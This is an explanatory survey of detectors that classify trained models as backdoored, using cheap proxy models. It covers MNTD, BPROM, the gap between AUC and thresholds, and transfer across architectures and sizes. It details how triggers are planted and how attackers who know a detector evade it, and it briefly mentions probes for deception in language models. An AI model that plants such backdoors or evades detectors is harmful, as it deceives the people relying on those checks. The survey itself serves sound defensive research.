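# Small proxy models for building detectors: what transfers to large models and what does not

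## What a proxy population is and what it means for a detector to transfer

A model detector is a program that takes a trained machine-learning model as input and classifies it, most often by whether someone has hidden a harmful behaviour in it. Many organisations download models from public repositories or buy them from vendors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, points out that these users can often see little or none of the training data. They therefore need a way to check the model itself. TrojAI ran in rounds, and in each round it supplied clean and sabotaged models to competing research teams, who built detectors to tell them apart. People who build detectors usually have no written rule for what a sabotaged model looks like, so they fit a classifier to examples, each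 of which is a whole model with a known label.

Such examples are hard to come by. Someone building a spam filter can collect a hundred thousand emails and pay people to label them, but nobody can do this with large language models. People who publish a sabotaged model do not say so, and where a fault arises by itself in training, the ground truth is often unknown, according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). The builder can instead train a batch of models and plant the fault in half of them, so that the labels are known from the start. This is too expensive to do with frontier language models, which need tens of thousands of graphics processors. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe developers working at a scale where they can train a model only once. A detector needs far more than one example, so the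 examples have to be cheap. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used 500 for each of their detectors, and Meta Neural Trojan Detection uses thousands.

The target model is the model someone wants a verdict on, and a proxy model is a cheaper model that stands in for it. A shadow model is a proxy that the detector's builder has trained with a known label, and all the models with known labels form the labelled population. The term "shadow model" comes from privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained imitations of a target model on data they knew, then used them to learn how to tell whether a given record was in the target's training data. A detector transfers if what it learned from the proxy models still holds for the target model.

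### Backdoors and the general recipe

The usual test fault is a backdoor, also called a trojan. For example, someone with access to the training pictures for a traffic sign classifier could add stop signs that carry a particular sticker, called the trigger, and label them as speed limit signs. The trained classifier would still recognise ordinary signs, but it would classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, say that a backdoor succeeds if the model performs about as well on clean inputs as a model without a backdoor, and misbehaves with high probability on inputs with the trigger. Because of the first condition, an ordinary accuracy test doesn't help a buyer who does not know the trigger to detect the backdoor.

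Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, who use the stop sign as their opening example, also write down the general recipe for a learned detector:

1. Train shadow models $f_1, \dots, f_m$, some with the property of interest and some without, and record a label $b_i$ for each.
2. Choose a function $\mathcal{F}$ that turns a model into a list of numbers, its features, and compute $\mathcal{F}(f_i)$ for every shadow model.
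3. Fit a meta-classifier, which is an ordinary classifier except that each of its inputs describes a whole model, to the pairs $(\mathcal{F}(f_i), b_i)$.
4. Compute $\mathcal{F}(f_{\text{target}})$ and feed it to the meta-classifier, which returns a score.

This method is not specific to backdoors. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) describes much the same algorithm for detecting a property of a model's training set.

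Much of the difficulty is in choosing $\mathcal{F}$. The features must differ between faulty and clean models, and they must have the same form for small and large models, or the meta-classifier cannot take the target's features as input.

A behavioural detector takes its features from a model's outputs on chosen inputs. If the builder picks $k$ inputs and the models have $c$ output classes, each model yields $k \times c$ numbers, whatever its size or internal design. The builder only needs to be able to query the target model. The method's weakness is that it depends on which inputs the builder chooses, because a backdoored model acts like a clean one on most inputs.

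A weight-based detector examines a model's parameters without running the model, so it doesn't require guessing the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built one for LoRA adapters, small files of low-rank weight changes that fine-tune a fixed base model. They take the changes to four weight matrices in one layer and summarise each matrix with five statistics, including its overall size, how far a single direction dominates it, and how heavy-tailed its entries are. They then feed the resulting 20 numbers into a logistic regression. Raw weights would make poor features for a general detector because, as Reese and colleagues explain, the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so weights in the same position in two networks may serve different functions. One of the TrojAI methods therefore sorts the weights before comparing them.

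Linear probes use activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes them as logistic regressions on those activations. The probe computes $s = w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the activation vector and the builder has fitted $w$ and $b$ to labelled cases. A probe usually judges one answer at a time, not a whole model. The activation vector of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open language model, has 1,536 entries, and that of the 7-billion-parameter version has 3,584. A probe with 1,536 weights therefore can't be used on the larger model until someone finds a common way to represent both models' activations.

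### How a proxy can differ from its target

The most obvious difference between a proxy and the target model is parameter count. For example, an experimenter trains a model with one billion parameters to answer a question about one with 90 billion. König and colleagues note that if a behaviour emerges only above a certain size, no proxy below that size can show it.

A proxy can also be under-trained, meaning that it has the target's full parameter count but less training data. Detector builders often have no choice about this, because a small clean dataset is not enough to train a good model of any size. Under-training may matter a good deal. When the TrojAI evaluators tested detectors under varied conditions, they found many of them robust to the models' architecture and source dataset but extremely sensitive to the models' accuracy, and under-trained models are usually less accurate.

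Two models with the same number of parameters can still differ in architecture, with different numbers of layers and different internal dimensions. They can also differ in training recipe. TrojAI trained its models from scratch where it could, each from its own random starting point, which gave a varied population. It lacked the resources to do this for language models, so it fine-tuned them instead, and many fine-tuned copies of one source model have similar weights. Reese and colleagues say that this made detection significantly easier, because a detector can subtract the source model's weights and inspect what remains. A good result on a fine-tuned population is therefore weak evidence about models trained from scratch. Outside the detection literature, too, changing the recipe seems to do more harm than changing the scale. König and colleagues collect many cases in which small training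 runs predicted the loss of large ones well, but find that the predictions break down especially across different recipes.

The last difference is that the builder planted the fault, and a larger budget would not remove it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and compared their activations with those of the base models on unrelated text. The activation differences alone revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that such traces are artificially strong. A detector fitted to models like these could be detecting the narrow training rather than the fault.

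A planted behaviour can also be harder to detect than a natural one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the usual ways of planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, and that this damage can make the behaviour harder to find. Across 19 small models with planted quirks, the logit lens, a technique that translates intermediate activations into words, worked better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76). So the builder of a detector cannot assume whether a planted behaviour will be easier or harder to detect than a natural one.

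The label "clean" means only that nobody planted a trojan in the model. The TrojAI teams found that clean models learn shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that these "natural trojans" often set off the detectors.

### Ranking and thresholds

A meta-classifier returns a score, and a user needs a decision. Two measures describe how good the scores are, and they can disagree completely.

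The AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC) measures ranking. It is the probability that a random faulty model scores above a random clean one. With $n_1$ faulty models that have scores $s_i$, and $n_0$ clean ones that have scores $r_j$, and no ties,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : s_i > r_j\}}{n_1 n_0}.$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that score above a threshold the user has fixed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreak attempts, distinguishes the nominal false positive rate, which the builder aimed for when setting the threshold, from the realised rate on new material.

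Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to eight small proxies and eight large targets.

| | Clean models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Small proxies | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 |
| Large targets | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |

On the proxies, a threshold of 0.40 makes no mistakes. On the targets, every backdoored model still scores above every clean one, so all 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUC remains 1.0. But all four clean targets score above 0.40, so the false positive rate at that threshold rises from 0 to 100%. The AUC does not reflect this change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to every score, or applying any other increasing function, leaves the AUC the same. If one backdoored target had scored 0.52 instead of 0.75, it would have scored above only one of the four clean models,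 and the AUC would have dropped to 13/16, or 0.81.

This happens with real detectors. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how unevenly an adapter's weight changes are spread over its parts. At rank 16 (the rank sets how many parameters an adapter has), a threshold of 1.052, in units of one ten-thousandth, separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones without error. Lelle then trained three clean and three backdoored adapters at each of two other ranks. At rank 32, the clean ones scored 1.255 to 1.281 and the backdoored ones 1.304 to 1.343, so the old threshold flagged all of them. At rank 8, every adapter scored below 0.86, so it flagged none. The AUC was 1.000 at all three ranks, but at ranks 8 and 32 this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a meaningless score would perfectly separate groups this small one time in twenty. The threshold,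 however, clearly failed at both ranks. This is easy to fix because the rank is in a file that comes with the adapter, so a user can set a threshold for each rank.

Thresholds can fail in the same way when the model stays fixed and only the texts change. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested an activation-based detector of rule violations on kinds of text not used in its calibration. The mean AUC fell from 0.849 to 0.728, still well above chance. With a threshold carried over from other domains, the false positive rate rose as high as 77 to 94%.

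Most published figures measure how well a detector ranks models. TrojAI at first scored its competitors by cross entropy, which heavily penalises a confident wrong probability. Early detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and the teams spent much of their time adjusting those probabilities, so the programme moved to AUC. AUC is reasonable for comparing methods, but a high place on the leaderboard does not show that anyone could have chosen a working threshold in advance.

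### Three strengths of transfer

The claim that a detector transfers can therefore mean different things. In the weakest sense, only the method transfers. The builder trains a new labelled population on the new kind of model and fits a new detector, which works again. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this for three families of language model, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly. But each had its own fitted weights and threshold, and the most informative statistic differed from family to family. This kind of transfer is good enough for adapters, because it is practical to train another few hundred. It doesn't help with a full-size frontier model, because nobody can train a whole population of them.

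Ranking transfer is stronger. The unchanged detector still scores faulty models above clean ones in the new population. Somebody who runs a repository can then sort uploads by score and inspect the top of the list, and a few clean models of the new kind may be enough to set a new threshold. Some detectors reach this level only with an adjustment. *Rift* (2026) reports a linear probe for deception that transferred from one model family to another after its inputs were rescaled separately for each model. This rescaling needs a batch of activations from the new model, but no labels. The result across families was mixed once the experiment controlled for prompt length.

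With threshold transfer, a user can apply the detector with its old cut-off to an unfamiliar model and act on the result. This is the kind of transfer that a buyer with a single large model needs, and it is the hardest to demonstrate. In a possible example from Lelle, a behavioural detector with a threshold set on adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly classified all seven adapters tried on the 7-billion-parameter one. Six of the seven were backdoored, so the evidence on false positives comes from a single clean adapter. A detector that wrongly flags half of all clean models would have a 50% chance of passing that test.

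## Meta Neural Trojan Detection: thousands of undertrained classifiers

Xu and colleagues wrote down the four-step recipe for Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a behavioural detector that they posted in 2019 and published in 2021. Later researchers have often used it as a baseline. MNTD works from the target model's output probabilities on ten inputs. Its user also needs a small clean dataset for the same task, but not the target's training data.

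MNTD is intended for operators of model marketplaces and buyers who lack the data to train a good model themselves, so Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on 2% of the available data. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the shadow models classified only 39% of test pictures correctly, while the target models reached 61%. The shadow and target models had the same architecture and the same number of parameters, so MNTD's main results concern transfer from badly trained models to somewhat better ones of the same size.

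*Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019), posted shortly before MNTD, also describes training hundreds of clean and poisoned image classifiers and optimising a few input images so that a model's outputs on them reveal a backdoor. MNTD's own contribution is mostly how it produces the backdoored half of its model population.

### Jumbo learning

A builder who does not know which trigger an attacker chose can't simply copy it into the shadow models. Xu and colleagues instead draw a new random backdoor for every backdoored shadow model, a procedure they call jumbo learning. If $\mathbf{x}$ is a clean input, the poisoned version $\mathbf{x}'$ and its new label $y'$ are

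$$\mathbf{x}' = (\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{m})\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{m}\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{t} + \alpha\,\mathbf{x}\big), \qquad y' = y_t .$$

The mask $\mathbf{m}$ is a grid of zeros and ones that fixes the trigger's shape and position, $\mathbf{t}$ is the trigger pattern, and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. The transparency $\alpha$ is the share of the original input that remains under the trigger. The input changes only where the mask is 1. There, a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a trigger value of 0.9 becomes 0.9 if $\alpha = 0$ and 0.27 if $\alpha = 0.9$. The same formula can describe both a small opaque sticker and a faint pattern over the whole picture. For sound recordings, the mask marks a stretch of time.

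The builder makes each backdoored shadow model as follows:

1. Draw a random mask, pattern, transparency and target label, and a poisoning share $p$ between 5 and 50%.
2. Pick a share $p$ of the clean training samples, apply the formula to copies of them, and add the copies to the training set.
3. Train a model on the result.

For images, one in five sampled triggers covers the whole input, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 0.95. The rest are squares of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels at random positions, and a quarter of these are opaque while the others are partly transparent. For each task, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 shadow models with backdoors made in this way and 2,048 clean ones that differ only in their random starting weights. They trained 256 more of each kind for validation.

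### Tuning the queries

The features are the model's outputs on $k$ query inputs, joined end to end:

$$\mathcal{F}(f_i) = \mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(\mathbf{x}_1)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,f_i(\mathbf{x}_k)\,\big] \in \mathbb{R}^{ck},$$

or 100 numbers for ten queries and ten classes. The meta-classifier, a neural network with two layers, turns them into a score.

Because randomly chosen queries would seldom expose a backdoor, Xu and colleagues treat the query inputs as parameters and optimise them together with the meta-classifier's weights $\theta$:

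$$\min_{\theta,\;\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\,b_i\big).$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 for a backdoored shadow model and 0 for a clean one, and the loss $L$ is large when the score predicts the label poorly. The queries start as random noise. In each round, the builder runs them through the shadow models, scores the outputs and computes the loss. The builder then backpropagates the loss through the meta-classifier and the shadow models to the pixels of the queries, and adjusts $\theta$ and the pixels a little while keeping the shadow models fixed.

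Tuning the queries requires the parameters of the shadow models, which the builder has. The target model only has to process the ten finished queries. Text is an exception because words can't be changed by small amounts. For a film review task, Xu and colleagues therefore tuned the numerical vectors that represent words, so the user needs access to the layer of the target model that receives those vectors.

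Without query tuning, the AUC fell by as much as 30 points. The tuned queries for handwritten digits showed small local patterns, probably because most triggers in the shadow population were small patches.

### Detection on familiar tasks

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five tasks. For each task, they trained 256 clean target models and 256 backdoored ones per type of trigger, using 50% of the training data, which did not overlap with the defender's 2%. On CIFAR-10, each target model trained on 25,000 clean images and each shadow model on 1,000. The defender also never used any of the attacker's backdoor settings.

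The "clean only" column in the table below gives the AUC for a meta-classifier that was trained only on clean shadow models and flagged models that differed from them.

| Task | Shadow accuracy | Target accuracy | AUC, patch trigger | AUC, blended trigger | AUC, clean only (patch / blended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.1% | 98.5% | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.616 / ≤0.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 39.3% | 61.3% | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.640 / 0.738 |
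| Spoken commands | 66.0% | 83.4% | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.875 / 0.859 |
| Electricity use (business or home) | 79.7%* | 95.9%* | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.944 / 1.000 |
| Film reviews | 72.6% | 74.7% | 0.892 | not tested | ≤0.5 / not tested |

*For electricity use, these figures are the classifiers' own AUC, because the two classes differ greatly in size.

MNTD's average AUC with both kinds of shadow model is just above 0.97. None of the four rival detectors did well on every task. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, reached 0.92 on MNIST patches but only 0.54 on CIFAR-10 patches. Only on the film reviews did another detector beat MNTD, and that detector needs the target's training data.

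Training on clean models alone would save the builder from guessing what backdoors look like, but it was unreliable. Xu and colleagues leave the reason open. One likely cause is that a clean target model differs from the clean shadow models because it was trained on 25 times as much data. A detector that flags anything unusual can't distinguish that difference from a backdoor. Including backdoored shadow models in the training at least gives the detector examples of the difference it should look for.

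With only 128 clean and 128 backdoored shadow models, MNTD already did well on patch backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, and its AUC kept rising as more shadow models were added. Each shadow model took only seconds to train, so training thousands was practical.

### Unfamiliar backdoors and substitute data

Xu and colleagues then tested the detector on backdoors that jumbo learning had not produced. Some used new trigger shapes, such as an apple, a heart and a watermark, which change many more pixels than the 5×5 patches in the shadow population. The AUC for these was 0.967 to 0.999 on MNIST and 0.894 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10. The AUC was 0.932 to 1.000 across the five tasks for scattered triggers, such as one altered pixel in each corner of a picture, or "yes" at the start of a review and "oh" at the end.

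Every backdoor in the shadow population sends triggered inputs to a single label. In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger shifts each class to the next one, so that a model classifies a 3 as a 4. Detectors that search for one suspicious label tend to fail on these backdoors, and Neural Cleanse fell to about 0.5. MNTD reached 0.986 on CIFAR-10 and more than 0.999 on MNIST and the electricity data. On the other two tasks, the all-to-all backdoor did not work well enough to test.

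The shadow models also all got their backdoors from poisoned training data. An attacker can instead modify a finished model without its original training set, or plant a latent backdoor that becomes active only after the user fine-tunes the model. MNTD's AUC on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 1.000 and 0.989 for modified models, and 0.991 and 0.928 for latent backdoors.

In the last of these tests, the defender had no data from the target's source. Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models for MNIST on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 they picked ten roughly matching classes from TinyImageNet, with rockets in place of airplanes and camels in place of horses. The shadow models' accuracy fell further, to 82% on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10. Detection suffered little on MNIST, where the AUC was 0.988 for patches and 0.996 for blended triggers. On CIFAR-10 the AUC fell from 0.920 to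 0.834 for patches and from 0.955 to 0.938 for blended triggers.

These results are good evidence that a detector can recognise kinds of backdoor it was not fitted to. They provide much less evidence about how it would perform on unfamiliar models, because the shadow and target models shared an architecture.

### Unfamiliar architectures

Xu and colleagues did run one test across architectures. They used six well-known image networks on the task of telling dogs from cats in ImageNet pictures, and gave the defender 10% of the data because these networks are harder to train. Each network in turn was the target, with 16 clean and 16 backdoored copies, and the shadow models came from the other five. The AUCs were:

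| Target architecture | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.813 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.820 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.840 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.859 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.879 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.898 |

The paper reports 64 shadow models for each of the five architectures, 32 clean and 32 backdoored, which makes 320, but it gives the total as 640. Perhaps there were 64 of each kind. Either total is far smaller than the 4,096 used in the main experiments, and Xu and colleagues expect that more shadow models would have improved the result. The small number of target models is a bigger limitation. With 16 clean and 16 backdoored targets, an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.07. All six figures are clearly better than chance, but the differences between them may be noise.

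*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) objected early on that building a training set of whole networks takes a lot of computation, and that it was unclear whether the resulting detector would work on varied and unforeseen architectures.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, ran a much larger test. They gave the defender 45% of the training set because they thought shadow models trained on too little data would behave erratically. They trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored shadow models for each of three architectures, then applied MNTD to new models of those three architectures and three others. On German traffic signs with patch triggers, the AUC was 0.87 to 0.97 for the familiar architectures and 0.52 to 0.57 for the unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, it was about 0.7 for the familiar architectures and 0.52 to 0.58 for the unfamiliar ones. On MNIST, the AUC for unfamiliar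 architectures was higher, at 0.58 to 0.82.

They attribute this to MNTD's features depending heavily on the architecture. When they plotted the outputs of many models on the same tuned queries, the models grouped by architecture, and each unfamiliar architecture had its own region, so the meta-classifier had to classify points in regions where it had no training examples. To fix this, Yang and colleagues added layers between the outputs and the detector. They trained these layers so that a second network could not predict a model's architecture from the features, and so that the same backdoor gave similar features in different architectures. For traffic signs, this raised the AUC on MobileNetV2 from 0.57 to 0.94, but on EfficientNetB0 only from 0.52 to 0.62.

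The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Xu and colleagues used five architectures in the shadow population and a task with only two classes. Yang and colleagues also got better results on ImageNet pictures, where the AUC for patch triggers stayed above 0.72 on all eight architectures they tried. The choice of shadow architectures also matters. When Yang and colleagues replaced a simple convolutional network in the traffic sign population with MobileNetV2, MNTD's AUC on ShuffleNetV2 rose from 0.52 to 0.82, but its AUC on the simple network, which was no longer in the population, was only 0.53. MNTD can evidently work on a new architecture if the shadow population includes a similar one, but a user with only query access may not know the target's architecture.

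### The threshold and the degree of training

These figures are all AUCs, which are computed without choosing a threshold, but a buyer with one model needs a threshold to classify it. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran MNTD's released code and found that it used the median score of the test models as the threshold. This works when half of the test models are backdoored and the user has all of them, but not for a user with a single model, who can only compute the median score of the shadow models.

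With that threshold, MNTD failed for all ten meta-classifiers that Qiu and colleagues tried, five on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was between 49.8 and 52.5% on test sets that were half clean and half backdoored. One MNIST meta-classifier had a shadow-model threshold of −4.69, while the median score of the targets was 15.70. Since the same scores ranked the models almost perfectly, an accuracy of about 50% means that practically every target, clean or backdoored, scored above the threshold. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) reimplemented MNTD and report the same failure in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*. Fully trained targets generally scored above the shadow-model threshold, so clean ones were flagged too.

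MNTD's main result is that the detector's ranking of models transfers to the targets, but its threshold does not. A few clean targets might be enough to set a new threshold. However, Qiu and colleagues found that the score also depends on how thoroughly the target was trained, which can distort the ranking too.

The released code trains each shadow model for 100 passes over 2% of the data and each target for 4 passes over 50%, with the same batch size. For CIFAR-10, this comes to 1,000 weight updates in both cases, although the shadow models saw fewer distinct images. The targets were also far from fully trained. Their accuracy was 61%, while Yang and colleagues, who also used about half of the data, reached 86% with a network that had the same number of layers of each kind.

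Qiu and colleagues kept the meta-classifier fixed and changed how the targets were trained. When they trained the clean CIFAR-10 targets for 8 passes instead of 4, the AUC for patch triggers fell from 0.96 to 0.50. When they cut the backdoored targets from 4 passes to 1, the AUC for blended triggers fell to 0.65. Changes to the batch size and the amount of data had similar effects. In each case, better trained models got higher scores. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the meta-classifier mainly measures how far a model has converged. On this view, a backdoored model scores higher because its response to the trigger always converges.

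These tests are rather harsh because they vary the training of clean and backdoored targets separately, creating a difference that makes detection harder. The ranking might have held if all targets had been trained for 8 passes. But models in a marketplace have varied training histories, and a thorough developer's clean model could easily be listed alongside a careless attacker's backdoored one.

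Qiu and colleagues also tested the detector on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models of another architecture, VGG11, all trained to convergence with about 80% accuracy. The AUC was 0.43, which is indistinguishable from chance for so few models. When the clean models were trained for twice as many passes as the backdoored ones, the AUC fell to 0.13, so most clean models scored above most backdoored ones. The change of architecture may explain part of this failure.

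The results of Yang and colleagues help a little to separate the two causes. Their shadow and target models were both well trained, and both populations included the simple convolutional network. MNTD's AUC on that network was 0.97 for traffic signs with patch triggers, so the method can work on well-trained models when the proxies are equally well trained. On CIFAR-10 it was only 0.68, compared with 0.92 in the original paper. The comparison is loose because Yang and colleagues had fewer shadow models and mixed three architectures, but the original CIFAR-10 result may have been partly due to the targets being undertrained.

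### Attackers who know the detector

Xu and colleagues found that an attacker who had the meta-classifier's weights and the tuned queries always evaded the basic version of MNTD, with almost no loss of accuracy in the model or weakening of the backdoor. Keeping the detector secret would prevent this, but they also offer a version that works even if the attacker knows the method.

In this version, MNTD-robust, the defender gives the meta-classifier random weights, leaves them fixed, and uses the shadow models only to tune the queries. The defender can draw new weights for each batch of models to be checked, so even an attacker who knows the whole procedure can't know the weights in advance. The shadow population, which takes the most compute, stays the same.

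Against ordinary backdoors, MNTD-robust had AUCs from 0.844 to 1.000, with an average of 0.96, slightly below the basic version. Against attackers who tried to evade it, its AUCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.973, with an average of 0.89. CIFAR-10 with blended triggers was the worst case in both tests. On CIFAR-10 patches and film reviews, the random meta-classifier did better than the trained one even without an evasive attacker (0.970 against 0.920, and 0.968 against 0.892). The shadow models therefore seem to contribute mostly through the queries rather than the meta-classifier's weights.

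The attackers in this test trained their models against one random meta-classifier, and the models were then tested on a different one. Xu and colleagues did not test an attacker who prepares for many random meta-classifiers, so the 0.89 may be optimistic.

### Why poor proxies might be enough

A model with 39% accuracy can help train a detector for better models, probably because a backdoor is much easier to learn than the task itself. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the training loss separately on clean and poisoned pictures. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. For six of them, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes. A network needs many examples to learn what a deer looks like, whereas a trigger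 is a simple clue that always goes with the same label.

Backdoors also need few poisoned examples. Li and colleagues note that some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100. A CIFAR-10 shadow model in MNTD trains on 50 to 500 poisoned pictures, so it can learn its backdoor even though 1,000 clean pictures are far too few to learn the real task. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this in their rerun, where the backdoored CIFAR-10 shadow models averaged 38% accuracy on clean pictures, but the trigger produced the attacker's label 82% of the time. On MNIST the trigger worked 86% of the time.

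Models usually learn backdoors first, but not always. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, confirms the general pattern and explains that poisoned samples all push the model towards the same class, so their updates add up. But with BadNets, the standard patch attack, the loss on poisoned samples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the model eventually learned the backdoor well. MNTD's patch triggers are of this type. A builder who undertrains proxies should therefore check that the trigger works in each trojaned one, since a proxy that has not learned its backdoor is a clean model mislabelled as trojaned.

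The same explanation accounts for MNTD's weakness. In a poor shadow model, the backdoor may be the only thing the model has learned thoroughly, so a confident response to an odd query is a good sign of a backdoor. A well-trained clean model has learned many things thoroughly and may respond with the same confidence. If that is what happens, undertrained proxies have the right fault, but it stands out too much, and the meta-classifier has no examples from which to learn to tell a backdoor from thorough training. Varying how long the shadow models are trained, both clean and backdoored, might correct this, but training them would take more compute.

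### Size

MNTD's main experiments use shadow models and target models of the same size, so they don't show whether small models can be used to build detectors for large ones. The closest test in the original paper is the dogs-and-cats experiment with ResNet-50 as the target. ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, is the largest of the six networks, so every shadow model in that run was smaller than the target, by a factor of roughly two to ten. The AUC was 0.84, in line with the results for the other five networks. This is mildly encouraging, but it comes from 32 target models and a modest range of sizes.

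Yang and colleagues tested MNTD across a larger gap in size, though size was not their subject. For the ImageNet tests, their shadow models were ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, none of which has more than about 12 million parameters. One target was ViT-L/32, a transformer with about 300 million. When the defender's ten ImageNet classes differed from the target's, MNTD's AUC on this transformer was 0.64 for both patch and blended triggers. On ViT-B/32, which has under a third as many parameters, it was 0.67 for patch triggers and 0.69 for blended ones. Their own method reached 0.81 and 0.68 on the larger transformer. For patch triggers on the three architectures used as shadow models, MNTD's AUCs were 0.73 to 0.87. The drop on the transformers could come from their size, but they also work quite differently from convolutional networks and had started from pretrained weights, whereas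 shadow models in this literature usually start from random ones. Isolating the effect of size would require fitting the detector on narrow versions of one architecture and testing it on wide versions trained with the same recipe.

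## BPROM: fewer shadow models and an added prompting step

MNTD trains thousands of shadow models because its meta-classifier needs examples of many kinds of backdoor before it can recognise an unfamiliar one. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only 20. Its behavioural detector, BPROM, first adapts every model to a small new task, on the theory that a backdoored model will adapt badly.

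### Visual prompting

Visual prompting makes a trained image classifier do a different job without changing its weights. The user shrinks each picture from the new task and surrounds it with a border of coloured noise, which is the visual prompt. The border is the same for every picture, and the user adjusts its pixels until the classifier gives the right answers. If $f$ is the frozen classifier, $V(x\mid\theta)$ is picture $x$ inside a border with pixels $\theta$, and $D_T$ is the dataset for the new task, the user looks for

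$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_T} L\big(f(V(x\mid\theta)),\,y\big).$$

A builder who has the weights can backpropagate the loss through the classifier to the border. This works for shadow models, but BPROM's target is a black box that returns only class probabilities. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest a gradient-free method such as CMA-ES for the target. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidate borders from a bell-shaped distribution, queries the model with each, and shifts the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest loss.

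### The procedure

1. Reserve a small clean dataset for the target's task. Huang and colleagues use 1, 5 or 10% of the test set, which for CIFAR-10 means 100, 500 or 1,000 pictures.
2. Train ten clean shadow models on it from different random starting weights, and ten backdoored ones on poisoned copies. The poisoning formula is MNTD's, but all the backdoors come from one attack, the BadNets patch.
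3. Learn a separate visual prompt for each shadow model on an external clean dataset, usually STL-10.
4. Run some random test pictures from the external dataset through each prompted shadow model and join the output probabilities end to end.
5. Fit the meta-classifier, a random forest of 10,000 decision trees, to these outputs and the known labels.
6. Learn a prompt for the target model, collect its outputs in the same way and give them to the forest.

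MNTD optimises one set of queries for all models, whereas BPROM uses ordinary pictures and optimises a border around them for each model. Each BPROM inspection therefore takes more queries than an MNTD inspection, which sends the target only ten.

The external dataset is meant to be unrelated to the target's task. STL-10 is unrelated to traffic signs, but nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10.

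### Why a backdoored model should adapt worse

A classifier maps pictures into an internal space that it divides into regions, one for each class. A trigger has to move a picture of any class into the attacker's target class, so in a backdoored model the target region borders all the others. The prompt has to match the new task's classes to these regions, and Huang and colleagues argue that the distorted layout makes this harder. They call the mismatch class subspace inconsistency.

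Their measurements fit this account. Backdoored CIFAR-10 models reached 33% accuracy on STL-10 after prompting if the backdoor had one target class, and 24% if it had two. With a blended trigger, accuracy fell from 53% to 40% as the share of poisoned training data rose from 5% to 20%. But these models were all backdoored, and detection depends on a gap between backdoored and clean models.

A version of BPROM with a single shadow model and no reserved data is a better guide to the size of that gap. Its F1 score was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on traffic signs. F1 combines the share of flagged models that are backdoored with the share of backdoored models that the detector flags. Flagging every model in a balanced test would score 0.67, so the signal is real but modest without a shadow population.

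### Results

The table gives BPROM's AUC with the 10% share of reserved data. All shadow and target models are ResNet18s. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, Huang and colleagues tested 30 clean and 30 backdoored targets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
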